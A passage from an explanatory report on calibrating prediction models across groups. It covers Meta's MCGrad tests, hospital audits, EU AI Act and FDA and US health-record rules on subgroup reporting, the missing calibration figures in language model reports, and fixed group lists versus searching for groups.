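where $h$ is 1 for cases in the leaf and 0 for all others. Several rounds are necessary because changing the scores changes which cases share a leaf. On the largest public datasets, MCGrad needed 20 or more. If even the first round makes predictions worse on the validation cases, the software leaves the original model alone.

This design also makes predictions faster. With 1,000 groups, a prediction took about 20 microseconds with MCGrad and about 5,000 with the original multicalibration algorithm, which has to check whether each case belongs to each group.

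### Meta's results on live models

Tax and colleagues ran live tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all of a model's scores with a single S-shaped curve. The version with MCGrad did significantly better in 24 of the 27, and Meta adopted it in those cases. A measure of how well the scores rank cases also improved in 24 models and got worse in none.

MCGrad improved the ranking of cases, which an overall recalibration using a single rising curve could not have done, because it can't change the order of the scores. The original models' errors must therefore have differed between kinds of case. Tax and colleagues give Brier scores for three of the models, which fell by about 0.5%, 1.6% and 7%.

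On a second platform, Meta compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower with MCGrad in 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% reduction. But in the worst tenth of models, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. In a later round with 65 models, ECE again fell in 86%, but rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth.

Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse. Most of the failures came from engineers' mistakes in specifying the data, such as using training and test cases that clearly came from different populations. The validation step can't catch such mistakes, because the validation cases come from the same source as the training cases. Even without such mistakes, a company's users could change after the correction, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad may then make predictions worse.

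The 86% is also less impressive than the 24 out of 27, because the models on the second platform had not been recalibrated before and any standard method would probably have produced some of the improvement. And ECE is an overall measure, so it can improve while a small group's scores get worse. Tax and colleagues published figures for calibration within groups only on 11 public datasets, not on live models.

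### Why Meta and earlier researchers disagree

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression was often as good as correcting by group and that group corrections could make predictions less accurate. On the public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. These figures cover a very large collection of groups that the researchers generated by combining features. On the shorter lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues used, the reductions were 54% and 16%, even though MCGrad was not given those groups.

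Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures used. Hansen and colleagues reported how far off the worst group was. Tax and colleagues used the noise-adjusted measure by Guy and colleagues, which rises with the amount of data even if the error stays the same. The smallest dataset, MEPS, has 11,079 cases and the largest has 3,207,990, about 290 times as many. The same error, in a group making up the same share of the data, would therefore score about 17 times as high on the largest dataset as on the smallest. MCGrad's biggest reduction, 93%, was on a dataset of that larger size, so it could reflect the removal of an error that was easy to detect but too small to matter.

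The two teams' results on MEPS roughly agree. Hansen and colleagues found that group correction made no clear difference, and MCGrad reduced the error of Meta's starting model by only 2.8%.

The starting model also affects the results. Tax and colleagues began every public test with logistic regression, a simple method that leaves MCGrad plenty to correct because it misses many patterns a decision tree can find. This can't explain the live test results, because all 27 of those models were already made of boosted trees. Meta has good evidence that group corrections can improve real predictions, but weaker evidence that they fix large errors in particular groups.

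### What people still have to choose

Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups and had no guidelines to follow, which matches earlier interviews about fairness with people in industry. Some teams hadn't settled which groups they wanted to protect. Others expected the definitions to change with the law or company policy. Still others only wanted better predictions and had no particular group in mind. The engineers were willing to try multicalibration only if it worked without tuning and didn't worsen the usual performance measures.

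MCGrad removes the need to list groups, but somebody still chooses the features and the outcome. If a team leaves out sex, the software can find an error like the one in COMPAS only if other features happen to be correlated with sex. If the hospital in Obermeyer's study had run MCGrad with cost as the outcome, the software would have searched thousands of groups for errors in predicted cost and left the error about illness in place.

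The minimum group size is less visible because it is a default setting. MCGrad requires at least 160 cases in a leaf. It also requires the sum of $f(x)(1-f(x))$ over the leaf to be at least 20, which stops the trees from pushing scores to 0 or 1 on little evidence. The second rule is much stricter than the first for rare events.

| Score of the cases in the leaf | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 160 |
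| 5% | 422 |
| 1% | 2,021 |
| 0.1% | 20,021 |

A group of 2,000 people with a risk of 0.1% would have only about two events, too few for a reliable correction, so a group can be too small to correct even when it has thousands of members. Meta chose its default settings by testing combinations on 35 internal datasets. It kept the combinations that never made predictions worse, then picked the one with the lowest average multicalibration error. A company that cared more about one small group than about the average might prefer different settings, but Tax and colleagues found that engineers are reluctant to change them.

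### Recent audits in hospitals

Most hospitals have far fewer cases than Meta, but some recent audits found that a simple correction was enough. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) examined a model that a large New York health system uses to find malnourished patients. Logistic recalibration, which adjusts all the scores together much like Platt scaling, improved calibration overall and across patient groups. This is the expected result when a model makes roughly the same error for everyone.

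*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) used the records of US military veterans to test a model that predicts which patients will keep using opioids for a long time. Calibration was worse for patients with severe illnesses and for those who had taken opioids before. Retraining improved the model's overall performance, but the errors for these groups persisted. These are also the patients a doctor would most want to identify, so a hospital would have been wrong to judge the retrained model only by its overall improvement.

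*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) shows that data from a single hospital can sometimes establish very little. The researchers built a model of stroke deaths from the records of 487 patients in northern Israel. It was a research model that was not in use, but the hospital's numbers are typical of what a local audit has to work with.

| Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | Observed ÷ predicted (95% interval) |
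|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish | 25.4 | 31 | 1.22 (0.86 to 1.73) |
| Arab | 15.6 | 10 | 0.64 (0.35 to 1.19) |
| All | 41.0 | 41 | 1.00 |

The predicted total matches the actual total only because logistic regression guarantees this for the patients used to fit it, so the two groups' errors cancel. If these errors are real, the model underestimates the risk to Jewish patients and overestimates it for Arab patients. But both intervals include 1, and the difference between the groups was barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), so a hospital that corrected the scores by group might either fix a serious error or introduce one.

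### Observation and experiment

Records from real use can show what people do with a score, which no benchmark can. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final decisions about most patients and could have made up for the algorithm's error, but they barely did. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the patients predicted to be sickest had been chosen.

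In these records, unlike in benchmarks, people's decisions can change the outcomes. If extra nursing kept high-scoring patients healthy, the algorithm would appear to have overestimated their risk. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. The problem is harder in courts, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The records therefore contain the least information about the people judges considered most dangerous.

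Experiments are better than observation at finding causes. The hospital's records showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, but many things could have produced that gap. Researchers showed how much the choice of outcome mattered by training three algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted.

Meta's live tests combine the two, since they compare two versions of a model on real traffic. But they are limited to the measures somebody chose for that model. Meta's system promotes a new version when it does significantly better on those measures, so a version that did so while making the scores worse for a small group of users would still have passed.

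## Documents: which groups laws and model reports require or disclose

Researchers chose most of the groups in the studies so far, though at Meta, software found them. A regulator could instead tell every developer which groups to test. The main European and American rules on high-stakes AI mention groups of people, but they mostly let developers decide which groups to report on and how to measure performance. Developers' own reports on leading language models rarely mention calibration.

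### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets some of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, its deployer.

Two parts of the Act cover performance by group. Under Article 13, in the European Commission's online text, the instructions for deployers must give the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons". Annex IV lists what the provider must document for regulators, including "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". Neither text mentions calibration. Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system, so the provider of a risk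 score could choose calibration, but another provider could report only the percentage of correct answers.

Accuracy alone can hide a calibration error. Suppose a diagnostic tool gives the correct diagnosis for 80% of men and 80% of women, but its average confidence is 80% for men and 95% for women. A table of accuracy by sex would show no difference, and doctors would trust the tool too much when diagnosing women.

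The Act's wording also covers groups of people rather than kinds of question. In the thousand-answer example, the model got 5 of the 20 questions about children's doses right. Suppose 180 of the general questions also concerned children, and the model got 153 of those right. It would then be right on 158 of the 200 questions about children, or 79%, at a stated confidence of 80%. A provider who reported on children as a group could show an excellent result, and neither text specifically requires a separate figure for drug doses. These duties probably wouldn't apply at all to a general chatbot that nobody markets for medical use.

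The duties don't bind anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private lender that buys a credit score in early 2027 and never changes it might therefore never receive a breakdown by group.

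### US rules on medical software

Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medical devices that contain AI has the closest thing to an official US list of groups. It recommends that a device's label explain performance "across important subgroups", such as those based on sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity of disease, geographic site and the equipment that collected the data. Including equipment is a good idea because a model can learn quirks of one hospital's scanner, and dividing patients by race might never reveal the resulting errors.

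The draft's examples of performance measures for labels include AUROC but not calibration. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 points to every woman's risk score would leave the AUROC for women unchanged.

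Positive predictive value (the fraction of flagged patients who have the disease), another of the examples, comes closer. The FDA suggests separate subgroup figures for each threshold where applicable. With those figures, a hospital could see whether flagged women were less likely than flagged men to have the disease. It still couldn't tell whether patients with a stated risk of 80% had the disease 80% of the time.

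For groups too small to measure, the draft sensibly suggests disclosing on the label that the training data included only a few such patients, for example those with a rare form of a disease. Doctors still have no error rate for the group, but the disclosure warns them not to rely on the average.

The guidance was still on the "B-list" of the FDA's guidance agenda in February 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. Much medical software also falls outside the agency's remit. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria, one of which is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. New FDA guidance in January 2026 allowed companies to sell more products without prior review, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*.

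Another federal rule has partly filled this gap, but it is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These include how well it performs and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), whether it uses demographic data. Developers had to report on validity and fairness but could choose the measures. In a letter about the proposed repeal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared this information to a nutrition label.

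The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished the requirement in October 2026, effective 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the arguments. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. Some said the labels' real readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety, which seems right, since clinicians don't compare vendors while on shift.

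From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the purchase contract. It could ask for something better, such as calibration by sex and age at each level of risk. A large hospital system may have the staff to write that clause and the bargaining power to get it, but a rural clinic probably won't.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for research articles on clinical prediction models, is the document that comes closest to asking for calibration by group. It gives calibration as an example of a performance measure and asks for results in key subgroups, but researchers decide which subgroups are key. The checklist does not bind a company that sells a model without publishing a study.

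| Document | Groups | What to report | Names calibration? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Persons or groups the system is for, "when appropriate" | Performance | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Persons or groups the system is for | Accuracy | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity, site and equipment, as examples | AUROC, sensitivity, predictive values and others, as examples | Not among the examples for labels | Draft, not binding |
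| US rule on health-record software | Developer's choice | Validity and fairness | No | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| TRIPOD+AI | Key subgroups, chosen by the researchers | Performance with confidence intervals | Yes | Voluntary |

### What language model developers publish

For their September 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The only report they found that did was an older one, OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

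| Year of report | Models | Calibration reported? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes, on part of one benchmark |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | No |
| 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS, OLMo 3 | No |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | No |

The GPT-4 report showed that calibration got much worse when OpenAI trained the base model to be a chatbot. On a subset of MMLU, expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Both figures pool all the subjects tested, so they don't show whether calibration worsened more in medicine than in history.

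Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call their review an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. They consulted the reports in May 2026, so the review can't cover models released later that year. Still, the same omission in nine reports from seven organisations is striking.

On most benchmarks, developers already know which answers were right and can ask the model for its confidence in each, so lack of data is a poor excuse for not reporting calibration. Calibration is harder to measure for long, open-ended answers, because it isn't clear what a single confidence score should refer to or what makes the whole answer right.

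Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to add a column for it. They also want paper reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw, like leaving out basic training settings.

They discuss a second proposal, from Kalai and colleagues (2025), which would change the scoring of the benchmarks themselves. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with probability $p$ of being right gains from answering only if

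$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This penalty would reward a model for declining to answer at the right times, but only around that threshold.

Either change would be much better than publishing nothing, but the errors about drug doses in the thousand-answer example would stay hidden, because the model's ECE was zero and a total score would average the doses with everything else. A column for each benchmark would separate mathematics from coding, but not paediatric doses from the rest of a medical exam. The proposal doesn't ask developers to publish calibration by subject, though they could do so with almost no extra work where a benchmark already has subject labels, as MMLU does.

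### Testing by ethnicity means collecting ethnicity

A provider can't directly compare a model's errors across ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, and European law restricts the use of such data. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Sensitive data include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so a provider wouldn't need this permission to check whether a model overstates women's risk, as COMPAS was found to do.

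The provider must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not suffice. It must secure the data, limit their re-use, give no other party access to them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These are reasonable protections for people who don't want a company to keep a record of their religion, but they also make errors harder to find later. If the mix of patients changed after the correction, the provider would have to collect the data again. The ban on access by other parties also seems to rule out giving the records to an independent auditor, so outsiders may have to trust the provider's analysis.

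The amendments extend the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. A chatbot developer could therefore use it to check whether the chatbot's confidence is less reliable for users from an ethnic minority. But the extension "does not create any obligation" to check, so a developer can decline to collect the data.

If a test relies on people volunteering the information, those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. The test would then have a small, unrepresentative sample of the people it was supposed to protect.

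### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list of groups would make developers' results comparable. If every vendor of a sepsis alert had to publish calibration for the same age bands, a hospital could compare two products within each band. A regulator could also enforce the list fairly easily, because a missing row is easy to see.

It would also make selective reporting harder. Suppose a model states 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups. Its developer tests 100 answers per group and publishes the five groups with the best results. By luck alone, those five will show overconfidence of about 5 points on average, half the true figure of 10. The developer needn't falsify anything and may not realise that the choice was misleading. If the groups did differ, the published results could be even further from the truth.

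A required list of groups can protect people whom the data would otherwise miss. If the list includes Thai speakers and the developer has only 30 questions in Thai, the developer has to publish either a very wide margin of error or a blank. Even a blank is useful to a clinic in Bangkok. Search software like Meta's would skip those 30 questions because there are too few to correct.

The main objection is that nobody can list every group that matters. Checking COMPAS by race, an obvious choice, hid the error by sex. Listing combinations soon becomes impractical. With two sexes, four age bands, five races, two ethnicities, three levels of severity, five sites and three types of scanner, the FDA's examples would give 24 separate groups and 3,600 combinations, most with too few patients to measure. Developers might also concentrate on the listed groups and neglect the others.

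A list of groups doesn't prevent selective reporting if the developer still chooses everything else. Kim and Kang showed how much the prompt alone can change measured confidence, and a developer could pick easy questions for a difficult group. A list worth enforcing would also need to specify the measure, the kind of confidence score and the source of the test cases.

### The case for searching

Searching can find errors in groups that no committee would have thought to include. For example, answers for which a model's reasoning compared several options were a useful group for correcting its scores, though they aren't a legal category. A search can also work without sensitive data when other features correlate with the missing attribute, as with Kim and colleagues' face classifier.

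But a search can produce groups that nobody can describe, like the mixed-subject regions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found. A developer can't write a useful warning label for them. Two developers who search their own models will also usually find different groups, so customers can't compare the results.

Searching for groups also allows selective reporting. A developer who wanted a clean result could use a small dataset, a high minimum group size or a short list of features, and then truthfully report that the search found nothing. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying which features to include, how small a group can be and who holds the test data, instead of specifying the groups.

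For a rare and dangerous subject such as children's doses, the list seems the better place to start. Search is weakest for small groups, but a developer who knows which group to test can collect more cases from it. Search makes more sense as a second check for large errors that the list missed. Roth and colleagues' contestable model could be used to keep extending the list, because it lets outsiders such as paediatricians propose groups. None of the rules in the first table gives outsiders that right.

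### Written rules and actual practice

A legal duty to report results by group doesn't mean that anyone has done the tests, or done them well. The EU's duties haven't started, so there is no record of compliance to examine. When they do start, deployers will get the instructions, but the fuller technical documentation is for regulators. Public bodies that enforce equality law will be able to request it through the authority that supervises the market, but the regulation gives patients no similar right.

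Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency running Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months of the pilot, over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency didn't announce the demands. The public learned of them in October 2026 because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for the records.

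In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These are statewide totals, and finding out whether the AI's mistakes fell mainly on one kind of patient or treatment would require the individual records.
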